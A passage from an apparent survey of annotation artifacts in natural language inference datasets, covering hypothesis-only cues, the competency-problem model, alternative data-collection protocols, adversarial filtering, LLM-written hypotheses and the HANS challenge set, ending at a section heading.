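Some of the cues also appear in the sample item about two dogs in a field that Bowman and colleagues showed to every SNLI worker. Serrano and colleagues list the 50 words most strongly associated with each label in SNLI. The entailment list includes "animals" and "outdoors", from the sample's entailed sentence, and the contradiction list includes "sitting" and "couch", from its contradiction. The neutral list includes "fetch", which is close in meaning to the sample's "catch a stick".

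Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the sample probably primed the workers. It replaces "dogs" with "animals", leaves out the number and adds a purpose clause beginning with "to".

The language models that Proebsting and Poliak prompted with the same instructions also seem to have copied the sample. Mistral used capitalized "There" 16,707 times, 99 percent of them in entailments. "Couch" was one of the strongest signs of contradiction in Mistral's data, and "catch" was a sign of a neutral hypothesis in Llama's. But a language model's tendency to copy from its prompt is only indirect evidence about people.

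Priming also cannot explain all the cues. People describing outdoor photographs might well write "outdoors" without prompting. The sample contains no negation, yet negation is a sign of contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI. Studies that vary the instructions can test the priming explanation directly.

### A model of biased writing

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a general theory of such cues, starting from the observation that a word's effect on the meaning of a text depends on its context. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in "not amazing" or in a sarcastic remark. The paper defines a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. For every word, p(label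 | word) would be 0.5 with two labels and one third with three.

Real datasets don't meet this condition, and Gardner and colleagues model the reason as a filter on what people write. In the simplest case there are two labels, and the writer associates a certain word with one of them:

1. The writer thinks of an example from an unbiased pool, in which the word occurs equally often with each label.
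2. If the example contains the word and has the other label, the writer rejects it with probability *r* and thinks of a new one.
3. The writer keeps any example that survives.

Of the examples in the pool that contain the word, half have the favoured label, and the writer keeps all of these. The other half have the other label, and the writer keeps a fraction 1 − *r* of them. The proportion of the favoured label among the kept examples is therefore

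p = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

Without any bias, *r* is 0 and *p* is 0.5. If the writer rejects one in five of the unexpected combinations, *r* is 0.2 and *p* is 1/1.8, or about 0.556. If the writer rejects all of them, *p* is 1. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model approximates the result of many kinds of bias, not that people think this way.

With three labels, the same argument gives *p* = 1 / (3 − 2*r*) if the writer rejects the word equally often with each of the other two labels. For "nobody" in SNLI, a *p* of 0.995 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.997, as if workers almost always rejected the word in entailed and neutral pairs. In MultiNLI, 48 percent of pairs with negation are contradictions, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.46.

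### Why more data does not help

A word's label proportions will rarely be exactly even, so Gardner and colleagues use a statistical test to separate bias from chance. If a word occurs *n* times and its true proportion is p, the observed proportion varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For an unbiased word in the two-label case, p is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25/n. The test measures how many standard errors the observed proportion is above 0.5:

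z = (observed proportion − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

SNLI's vocabulary has about 28,000 words, and testing each at the 1 percent level would flag hundreds of them by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1 percent by the number of tests. A word then needs a *z* of about 4.96. For a word with an *r* of 0.2, the expected proportion is 0.0556 above one half, so reaching the threshold takes about 0.25 × (4.96 / 0.0556)², or roughly 2,000 occurrences. (With three labels, the figure is about 2,100.)

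The table shows what happens to this word as the dataset grows.

| Occurrences of the word | Expected proportion | Standard error | Expected *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.556 | 0.035 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.556 | 0.011 | 5.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.556 | 0.004 | 15.7 |

Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but leaves it the same size, because the new examples pass through the same filter. Gardner and colleagues write that datasets deviate more from a competency problem as they grow, but in their own model only the number of detectable deviations grows. When they repeated the test on 24 percent of SNLI's training data, it flagged far fewer words, although the same people had written the examples under the same instructions.

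Adding writers reduces only the biases that differ from person to person. One writer's habit of using "sleeping" in contradictions might cancel out another's habit of avoiding it, but a habit they share stays in the data.

On the full SNLI data, the test flags many words that a ranking by PMI would miss. The two words with the highest *z* for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which are common in purpose clauses, and the highest for entailment is "there". None of these words is a strong cue, but they occur so often that chance can't explain their uneven spread across labels.

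The test also gives less weight to rare words. In Proebsting and Poliak's sample of SNLI, "consuming" occurs ten times, eight of them in entailments. Its PMI is 0.88, almost as high as the 0.92 for "sleeping", but its *z* is only about 3, compared with about 45 for "sleeping".

The threshold is less strict than it looks, because the test treats every occurrence of a word as independent. Bowman and colleagues found a few workers reusing the same sentence for many captions, and the test would count each copy as new evidence. This matters for words near the threshold but makes little difference for a word with a *z* of 45.

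### Which correlations are spurious

Gardner and colleagues conclude from their theory that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, for instance because a third variable affects both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few used this definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it held on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it was harmful. The answers differ for negation in SNLI. It is relevant to the task and people do use it, but the strength of its link with contradiction may not carry over to other data.

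In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that the theory treats very different correlations alike. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment the same, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation between "pizza" and the label is therefore spurious in the causal sense.

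Conversely, a word can matter to the label and still be uninformative by itself. If people wrote "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious", the word "delicious" would not predict a review's sentiment, although it would still affect each review's meaning. People negate adjectives less often than that, so "delicious" predicts praise even if the writers have no bias. Eisenstein concludes that researchers cannot identify the harmful correlations from word counts without knowledge of the task.

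This objection applies to some of the NLI cues. A vague sentence is true in more situations than a detailed one, so more premises entail it. "A person is outdoors" follows from a large share of SNLI's captions, while "A tall woman is walking to a birthday party" follows from very few. Even if a program paired sentences at random and experts labelled them, short and general hypotheses would be entailed more often. Gururangan and colleagues make a similar point about filtering out the Easy examples, arguing that a model needs examples of real relations, such as a dog being an animal, to learn them.

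Negation is linked to the label in two ways. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label from those that are necessary but not sufficient. In one of their examples, the premise says that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The pair would not be a contradiction without "not", so any competent reader has to use the word. Workers also tend to negate premises, which adds a second, avoidable link.

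*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) emphasizes the avoidable part, stating that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. That is plausible, but the two papers it cites for this claim measured cues in NLI datasets, not in ordinary text.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question the remedy that the theory suggests, which is to balance the labels for every word. They give a toy training set of four reviews:

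| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. But a model can still memorize the pairs, and one that has learned "very good means positive" will get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well would require "very good" to be negative half of the time, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, a dataset balanced for every combination of words, up to the length of its longest text, contains no information about the labels. The paired code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI show the same gap in the theory, because they predicted the label only in combination.

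Serrano and colleagues encountered this problem in real data. They weighted each SNLI training example to even out the label proportions of 3,866 words at once. The average gap for single words fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but in a sample of 200 two-word phrases it rose from 0.059 to 0.122. On MultiNLI, the method increased even the single-word gap.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balance would be undesirable. Readers rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, unless the context indicates otherwise. A model trained on data in which gifts made people happy and unhappy equally often would not learn this default.

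Serrano's co-authors Dodge and Smith had also worked on *Competency Problems*, but their later paper makes a narrower claim about single words. It applies the claim only to NLI and detecting duplicate questions, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial. In both tasks, the label describes a relation between two texts, so a word in one of them should not determine the label.

The objection about defaults is mainly about what models should learn from training data, but whether a benchmark score can be trusted depends on the test data. A cue can have a legitimate origin and still let a system answer without comparing the sentences. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe VQA2.0, a dataset of questions about images whose developers paired each question with a second image that changes the answer. An NLI test could similarly give each hypothesis three premises, one for each label. No feature of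 the hypothesis could then predict the label, however many words it involved, and "nobody" and "animal" would keep their meanings. Cues that depend on both sentences could remain.

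## Experiments on how examples are written and labelled

Word counts can show that a finished dataset contains cues, but not which step in creating it produced them. To find out, researchers have to change one step, collect new data and compare the hypothesis-only scores. If the classifier stays the same, any change in score comes from the data.

### Writing, editing and pairing

For the most direct comparison, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, gathered five sets of 8,500 pairs. All the premises came from Wikipedia, and about ten professional annotators from a pool of 19 worked on each set. One set followed MultiNLI's procedure. The other four each changed one thing:

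- *Paragraph*: the premise was a whole paragraph.
- *Edit premise*: each of the three text boxes already contained a copy of the premise, which the annotator edited to fit the label.
- *Edit other*: the boxes contained a different but similar sentence from Wikipedia.
- *Contrast*: annotators saw two similar premises and wrote one sentence that was true of only the first and one that was false of only the first. This produced no neutral pairs.

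The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, when trained on each set and tested on at least 300 further pairs of the same kind.

| Set | Labels | Both sentences (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI's procedure | 3 | 84.8 | 57.9 |
| Paragraph | 3 | 78.3 | 48.3 |
| Edit premise | 3 | 82.9 | 40.4 |
| Edit other | 3 | 82.5 | 45.1 |
| Contrast | 2 | 91.6 | 56.9 |

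Giving annotators a copy of the premise to edit reduced the hypothesis-only classifier's lead over guessing from about 25 points to about 7. Accuracy on full premise-hypothesis pairs fell by only 2 points, so noisier labels can't explain the classifier's smaller lead. The classifier's score on Contrast looks high because Contrast has only two labels, so guessing gets about 50 percent. The classifier scored 62.4 percent on a two-label MultiNLI sample of the same size.

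Under MultiNLI's procedure, 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions. When annotators instead wrote hypotheses by editing the premise, the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and no equally strong cue replaced it. One annotator, for example, contradicted a sentence about promoting Deaf people's rights by changing "promote" to "demote". Such edits keep most of the original wording, so the hypotheses for the three labels look more alike.

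Cues that can be detected only by comparing the premise and hypothesis may have remained. Under MultiNLI's procedure, entailed hypotheses contained an average of 2.3 words that were not in the premise, and neutral ones contained 4.5. When writers could edit the premise, the averages were 2.5 and 4.3.

Some of the improvement in this comparison may come from practice, because Bowman and colleagues ran the procedures one after another with overlapping annotators and gave them regular feedback that discouraged systematic patterns. They also wanted data for training models on other tasks, and MultiNLI's procedure worked best for that. They concluded that the cues it produces are tolerable in training data, but that the alternatives might suit test data.

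Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, went further and had crowdworkers only label sentence pairs that a program had assembled. For two of the datasets, the program searched news articles or Wikipedia for pairs of similar sentences. For another, it paired English Wikipedia sentences with machine translations of matching sentences in other languages. Labelling is cheaper than writing, so the same money bought about twice as many examples. The table compares these datasets with two that workers wrote in the usual way, using test sets of 219 to 234 pairs.

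| Source of the hypothesis | Text | Training pairs | Majority class (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by workers | News | 2,734 | 38.1 | 47.8 |
| Written by workers | Wikipedia | 2,740 | 35.5 | 32.1 |
| Similar sentence | News | 6,627 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| Similar sentence | Wikipedia | 6,174 | 45.0 | 44.6 |
| Translation | Wikipedia | 6,189 | 40.5 | 32.4 |

The classifier did not beat the majority-class baseline when trained on any of the automatically paired datasets or on the written Wikipedia data. When trained on the Wikipedia data, its score on each of the five test sets exactly matched the share of contradictions, which suggests that it always predicted "contradiction". The Wikipedia data does contain cues, the strongest being "never", but about 2,700 examples were evidently too few for the classifier to learn them reliably. Its failure on the paired datasets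 is therefore only weak evidence that they lack cues.

In the word counts, "never" was the strongest sign of contradiction in both written datasets, as it was in the professional annotators' work, so the habit of using it to write contradictions recurs with new writers and new texts. It was not among the strongest signs in any of the paired datasets. In the similar Wikipedia sentences, for example, "census", "population" and "2010" were signs of contradiction instead, possibly because sentences that give figures for different towns can easily seem to contradict each other.

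Automatic pairing also strengthened a cue that a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect, the word overlap between the two sentences. Vania and colleagues measured overlap as the number of distinct words the sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It averaged 24 percent for entailments and 18 percent for the other labels in the written news data, compared with 47 percent and 22 to 23 percent in the paired news data. A search for similar sentences finds many near-duplicates, which usually follow from the original. Models trained on the paired data also did worse on other inference tests, and the researchers conclude that writing examples is the best of the bad options.

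### Individual writers and instructions

Geva and colleagues, whose tests on unseen writers showed only small effects for MultiNLI, also measured personal style in two other ways.

Adding an identifier for each example's writer to BERT's input raised its accuracy on MultiNLI from 82.9 to 84.5 percent. Each writer supplied all three labels for a premise, so the identifier alone carries almost no information about the label. It must have helped in combination with the text, for instance because one writer's negations are a better sign of contradiction than another's. The gain is statistically significant but small compared with the 20 points by which a hypothesis-only classifier beats the majority class on MultiNLI.

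Geva and colleagues then trained BERT to recognize the five most productive writers from their examples. Its F1 scores were below 0.5 for MultiNLI and between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA, a question-answering dataset written by 132 people. Adding some of a new writer's examples to the training data raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points for CommonsenseQA and a similar dataset, but hardly at all for MultiNLI. This again suggests that MultiNLI's writers share habits.

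Workers may pick up shared writing habits from their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the sample items in the instructions for 14 benchmarks with the data that workers then wrote. On average, 73 percent of a benchmark's sample items followed one dominant word pattern, and so did about 61 percent of the collected examples. For Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 36 percent of the sample questions began with "What is the name", compared with about 59 percent of the workers' questions.

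That correlation could arise without priming, since a designer and a worker might both find the same question natural. To test for priming, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions from the instructions for two of the datasets, with and without the sample items. With samples, 68 percent of the questions about event duration used "how long", compared with 38 percent without. For Quoref, the share of questions asking for a name was 32 percent with samples and 8 percent without.

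The experiment only indirectly supports the suspicion that SNLI's example about two dogs primed its workers. None of the 14 benchmarks is an NLI dataset, and most are question answering. A common pattern also doesn't necessarily help predict the answer. If nearly every question starts with "how long", the phrase gives little information about which answer is correct. SNLI's instructions were riskier because they showed one sentence for each label, so a worker who imitated all three would reproduce a link between wording and label. None of these studies compared NLI data collected with and without the example, which would settle how much it contributed.

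### Filtering out what a model can predict

Researchers can also use a model to find examples that are too easy and replace or discard them, instead of changing what people write. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a variant of inference in which a system reads the start of a video caption and chooses the most plausible of four endings. The right ending usually came from the real caption. A language model wrote 1,023 alternatives for each caption, and a filter selected the wrong endings from these.

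In each round, the filter trained several simple classifiers on part of the data to distinguish real endings from generated ones. In the rest of the data, it replaced the generated endings that the classifiers easily identified with ones they misclassified as real. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60 percent to nearly chance, and crowdworkers then checked the result. FastText had scored 67.0 percent on SNLI without premises, but it scored only 29.0 percent on SWAG's 113,000 questions without context, where guessing gives 25 percent.

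But a stronger classifier given only the endings still reached 43.6 percent, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained. The best system with full context scored 59.2 percent, and people scored 88 percent. BERT scored above 86 percent before the end of the year.

In the follow-up paper, *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT scored 86.7 percent with the context and 74.8 percent without it. With no context and the words of each ending shuffled, it still scored 60.4 percent. When they repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75 percent, because all of the generated endings were too easy to distinguish from human ones. The original filter had removed only the differences that its own weak classifiers could detect.

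HellaSwag combined a better generator with BERT as the filter. BERT then scored 47.3 percent and people 95.6 percent. Newer models also pick up cues in HellaSwag. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, report that about 68 percent of models' answers stay the same without the question text. One model with 32 billion parameters chose the right ending about 65 percent of the time without that text. Another language model, which they used to check the items for errors, found grammar or spelling mistakes in 24 percent of the correct endings and 69 percent of the sets of wrong endings.

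Filtering can also be applied to an existing dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, used a method called AFLite on SNLI:

1. Train RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and use the network to turn every remaining pair into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining pairs at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it label the other.
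3. Give each pair a predictability score, the fraction of these classifiers that labelled it correctly when it was not in their training data.
4. Remove the most predictable pairs and repeat until few predictable ones are left.

Filtering reduced the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 72.0 to 48.5 percent, and RoBERTa's accuracy on full pairs fell from 92.6 to 62.6 percent. With a random sample of 92,000 pairs, the figures were 70.4 and 88.3 percent, so the smaller size explains little of the fall. On MultiNLI, filtering lowered hypothesis-only accuracy from 60.3 to 44.4 percent.

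The 62.6 percent score does not measure RoBERTa's true ability at inference. AFLite scores full pairs using RoBERTa's own representation and discards the predictable ones, whether the network solves them by sound inference or through a cue. Removing the examples a model finds easy would lower its score even on a benchmark without flaws. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are just easy.

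### Writing against a model

Filtering can also be part of the writing task. For *Adversarial NLI*, or ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each worker a short passage and a label, and asked for a hypothesis that fit the label but a model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the successful attempts, and the development and test sets contain only examples that passed.

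The first round used BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The next two used groups of RoBERTa models also trained on data from the earlier rounds. Together, the rounds produced about 163,000 training examples and 3,200 test examples. The table shows RoBERTa's test accuracy in each round. The labels are balanced, so guessing gives about 33 percent accuracy.

| Training data and input | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
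|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI, hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 |
| ANLI, hypothesis only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 |
| ANLI, both sentences | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 |

The cues from SNLI and MultiNLI no longer predicted the labels in ANLI. This was to be expected, because the models that ANLI's writers tried to fool had trained on the two earlier datasets, and a sentence that followed the usual cues would seldom fool them. But a classifier trained on ANLI's own hypotheses still beat guessing by 8 to 18 points. Nie and colleagues describe this as poor performance and attribute the remaining advantage to habits of phrasing, such as using more negation in contradictions.

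In ANLI's last two rounds, access to the premise improved accuracy by only about one point. A benchmark can therefore have a lower hypothesis-only score than MultiNLI even though models gain almost nothing from using the premise. Nie and colleagues considered whether poor training data was the cause, but the same ANLI-trained model scored about 86 percent on MultiNLI. They concluded that the test examples were too difficult for RoBERTa. The design contributed to that difficulty, because for those rounds, workers had selected examples that fooled RoBERTa.

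Nie and colleagues also reserved some workers for the test set, as Geva and colleagues recommended. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 53.7 percent on the whole ANLI test set and 49.7 percent on the reserved workers' examples. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, but four points is not negligible, although the reserved workers may have written harder examples.

### Hypotheses written by language models

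Vania and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a large language model could generate sentence pairs from scratch, but warned that this might add hard-to-diagnose biases. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested the idea using SNLI's instructions and measured how well the cues transfer between sources. Each row of the table shows results for a BERT classifier trained on one source's hypotheses, and each column gives the source of the test hypotheses.

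| Trained on | SNLI (%) | Llama 2 (%) | Mistral (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Every classifier did far better than guessing on every source. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses scored 68 to 81 percent on another model's, but only 51 to 65 percent on SNLI's, so the models' hypotheses share some patterns that are weaker in the human-written ones. Copying from SNLI is unlikely to explain these results, because the models' hypotheses had few words in common with the human ones for the same premise and label.

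Language models also repeat phrases more than a crowd of workers does. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. Each dataset has about 134,000 training pairs, a third of them contradictions, so the phrase appears in over a fifth of the contradictions. A single model brings the same bias to every premise, whereas the habits of thousands of workers vary.

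### When people disagree about the label

All of these comparisons treat the gold label as the right answer, but some pairs may not have one. Five people reached no majority label for 10 to 13 percent of the test pairs in Vania and colleagues' written datasets and 12 to 16 percent in their automatically paired ones, compared with 1.8 percent in MultiNLI. Vania and colleagues followed MultiNLI's procedure closely for the written data and suspect that the difference comes from the pool of workers, which would mean that how clear a label seems depends partly on who is asked.

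Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that disagreement over labels often persisted as they collected more ratings and gave raters more context. The ChaosNLI project (2020) collected 100 labels for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MultiNLI examples and also found many on which annotators remained divided. A single gold label does not show this disagreement, whether or not the hypothesis contains a cue.

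The two problems can also combine. In the part of SNLI that several people labelled, the writer's intended label counts as one of five votes. If the other four people split evenly between two labels, one of which the writer intended, the writer's vote decides the gold label. A system that has learned how writers phrase contradictions can then be marked correct on a pair that readers disagreed about. This may be one reason RoBERTa's 92.6 percent on SNLI is higher than the human figure of 88.1 percent. Another is that a system trained on many people's labels can predict the majority's choice more consistently than one person can.

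## Challenge sets on which shortcuts give wrong answers

Hypothesis-only baselines miss cues that depend on both sentences, such as word overlap. To find out whether a model relies on such a cue, researchers write examples in which the cue points to the wrong label. They call the result a challenge set. The method has four steps:

1. State the suspected shortcut precisely enough to predict the answer it would give to any example.
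2. Write some examples for which that answer is right, and similar ones for which it is wrong.
3. Train a model on an ordinary benchmark and test it on the new examples.
4. Compare its accuracy on the two groups.

A model that follows the shortcut will score close to 100 percent on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and close to 0 on examples where it gives the wrong one. A model that finds the sentences difficult and guesses will score about the same on both groups. Either model could have an overall accuracy of 50 percent, so comparing accuracy on the two groups is more informative than the total.

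*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) traces challenge sets to the test suites of the 1990s, including FraCaS. Test suite writers choose what each example tests, whereas ordinary benchmarks reflect how often each construction occurs in their source texts.

### Three heuristics and the HANS dataset

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had learned three shortcuts, which they call heuristics:

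- *Lexical overlap*: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- *Constituent*: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

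Each heuristic is a special case of the one before it. McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in MultiNLI's training data to which each heuristic applies and found that all three usually give the right answer.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share of pairs where it is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95 |
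| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95 |

Even the 261 contradicting pairs may do little to discourage the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for the heuristics. The acronym matches the name of Clever Hans, a horse that people believed could do arithmetic. Schlegel and colleagues recount that the horse was reacting to the questioner's body language.

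HANS has 30 templates, ten for each heuristic. In each set of ten, the heuristic gives the right answer for five templates and the wrong answer for the other five. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". A program filled in each template to make 1,000 examples, or 30,000 in all.

McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary to rule out other explanations for an error. The nouns and verbs combine plausibly in either order, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Some templates depend on knowing that a verb such as "believed" can introduce a clause. For these, they used only verbs that appear in each relevant construction at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data.

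HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is often unclear whether a non-entailed pair is neutral or a contradiction. McCoy and colleagues counted a prediction of either neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. Merging those two labels before training made little difference.

### How four models scored

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: DAM, which ignores word order; ESIM, which processes words in sequence; SPINN, which combines words into phrases by following a parse tree; and BERT. The table gives their accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 50 percent in each HANS column.

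| Model | MultiNLI | Heuristic right: overlap | Heuristic right: subsequence | Heuristic right: constituent | Heuristic wrong: overlap | Heuristic wrong: subsequence | Heuristic wrong: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

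Nine of the twelve scores on the misleading examples are below 10 percent. Over the whole of HANS, DAM was right about half the time and BERT about 55 percent. These totals are close to chance because the models labeled almost every example "entailment", not because they were guessing.

DAM could not have done better on the overlap examples, because "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" are the same input to a model without word order. ESIM has access to word order but did no better. SPINN had the lowest MultiNLI score of the four models but the highest score on the misleading subsequence examples, perhaps because the parse tree separates adjacent words that do not form a phrase.

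BERT's accuracy on the misleading examples varied a great deal from template to template.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 |
| Overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25 |
| Overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18 |
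| Overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39 |
| Overlap | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2 |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6 |
| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1 |
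| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0 |
| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10 |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50 |
| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0 |
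| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22 |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1 |
| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8 |

A few of these sentences would confuse a human reader, such as "The senators paid in the office danced," which most people have to read twice. But people can easily tell that senators mentioning an artist is different from an artist mentioning senators, and BERT got every example of that kind wrong.

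McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS. They recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers and kept the 95 who answered all ten control questions correctly. These workers got 76 percent of the examples right, compared with the 92 percent Nangia and Bowman had reported for workers on MultiNLI. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97 percent.

HANS is therefore harder than MultiNLI for people as well, but people make different errors. The workers scored 75 percent on the entailed examples and 77 percent on the non-entailed ones, while BERT averaged 97 and 12 percent. Difficulty alone would not produce such a large gap between BERT's two scores.

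### Retraining on examples that contradict the heuristics

The networks may have been unable to learn the distinctions that HANS tests, or MultiNLI may have provided too little training signal for them to do so. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a challenge set without training data can show only what a model learned from its original training set. With suitable training examples, researchers can also test whether the same kind of model can learn more.

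McCoy and colleagues therefore used the 30 templates to generate 30,000 examples that were not in the test set, and added them to MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs. The table shows accuracy before and after, with the three groups of misleading HANS examples averaged.

| Model | Misleading HANS examples, before (%) | After (%) | MultiNLI, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 2 | 67 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
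| ESIM | 1 | 100 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| SPINN | 6 | 97 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 12 | 100 | 84.1 | 84.4 |

BERT's accuracy on the misleading examples rose by 88 points, while its MultiNLI accuracy rose by 0.3. Comparing the two versions' MultiNLI scores would barely have shown that one had stopped using the shortcut on these constructions.

The training counts suggest why, since only 261 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, or about one in 1,500, contradict the overlap heuristic. At that rate, the matched development set of 9,815 pairs would contain six or seven, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The count of 261 covers only pairs in which every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so a looser preference for overlap could lower accuracy more.

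The versions of DAM and SPINN with the shortcut scored higher on the benchmark, by 6.4 and 3.1 points. McCoy and colleagues do not explain these differences. DAM ignores word order, and the added examples pair the same words with both labels, so it can fit them only by giving overlap less weight. Since overlap is a useful cue in MultiNLI, this would lower DAM's score.

BERT may have reached its perfect score after retraining by memorizing the 30 templates rather than learning how sentence structure affects inference. To check, McCoy and colleagues retrained the models five more times, each time withholding six templates and testing on those. On the 15 templates for which the heuristics are wrong, BERT averaged 56 percent when they were withheld from training, up from 12 percent when it was trained on MultiNLI alone. On the 15 for which the heuristics are right, it fell from 98 to 73 percent.

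These averages combine very different results. BERT's accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0 to 100 percent even when the researchers withheld them from the training data, but its accuracy on withheld misleading passives stayed at 0. When the researchers withheld only the entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy on those fell from 100 percent to 0. The training data still contained passives that were not entailed, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

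Another check used Dasgupta and colleagues' dataset of comparisons, in which the two sentences in each pair have the same words in a different order. The HANS-like training data raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, the kind most common in HANS, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones.

### Whether to blame the data or the model

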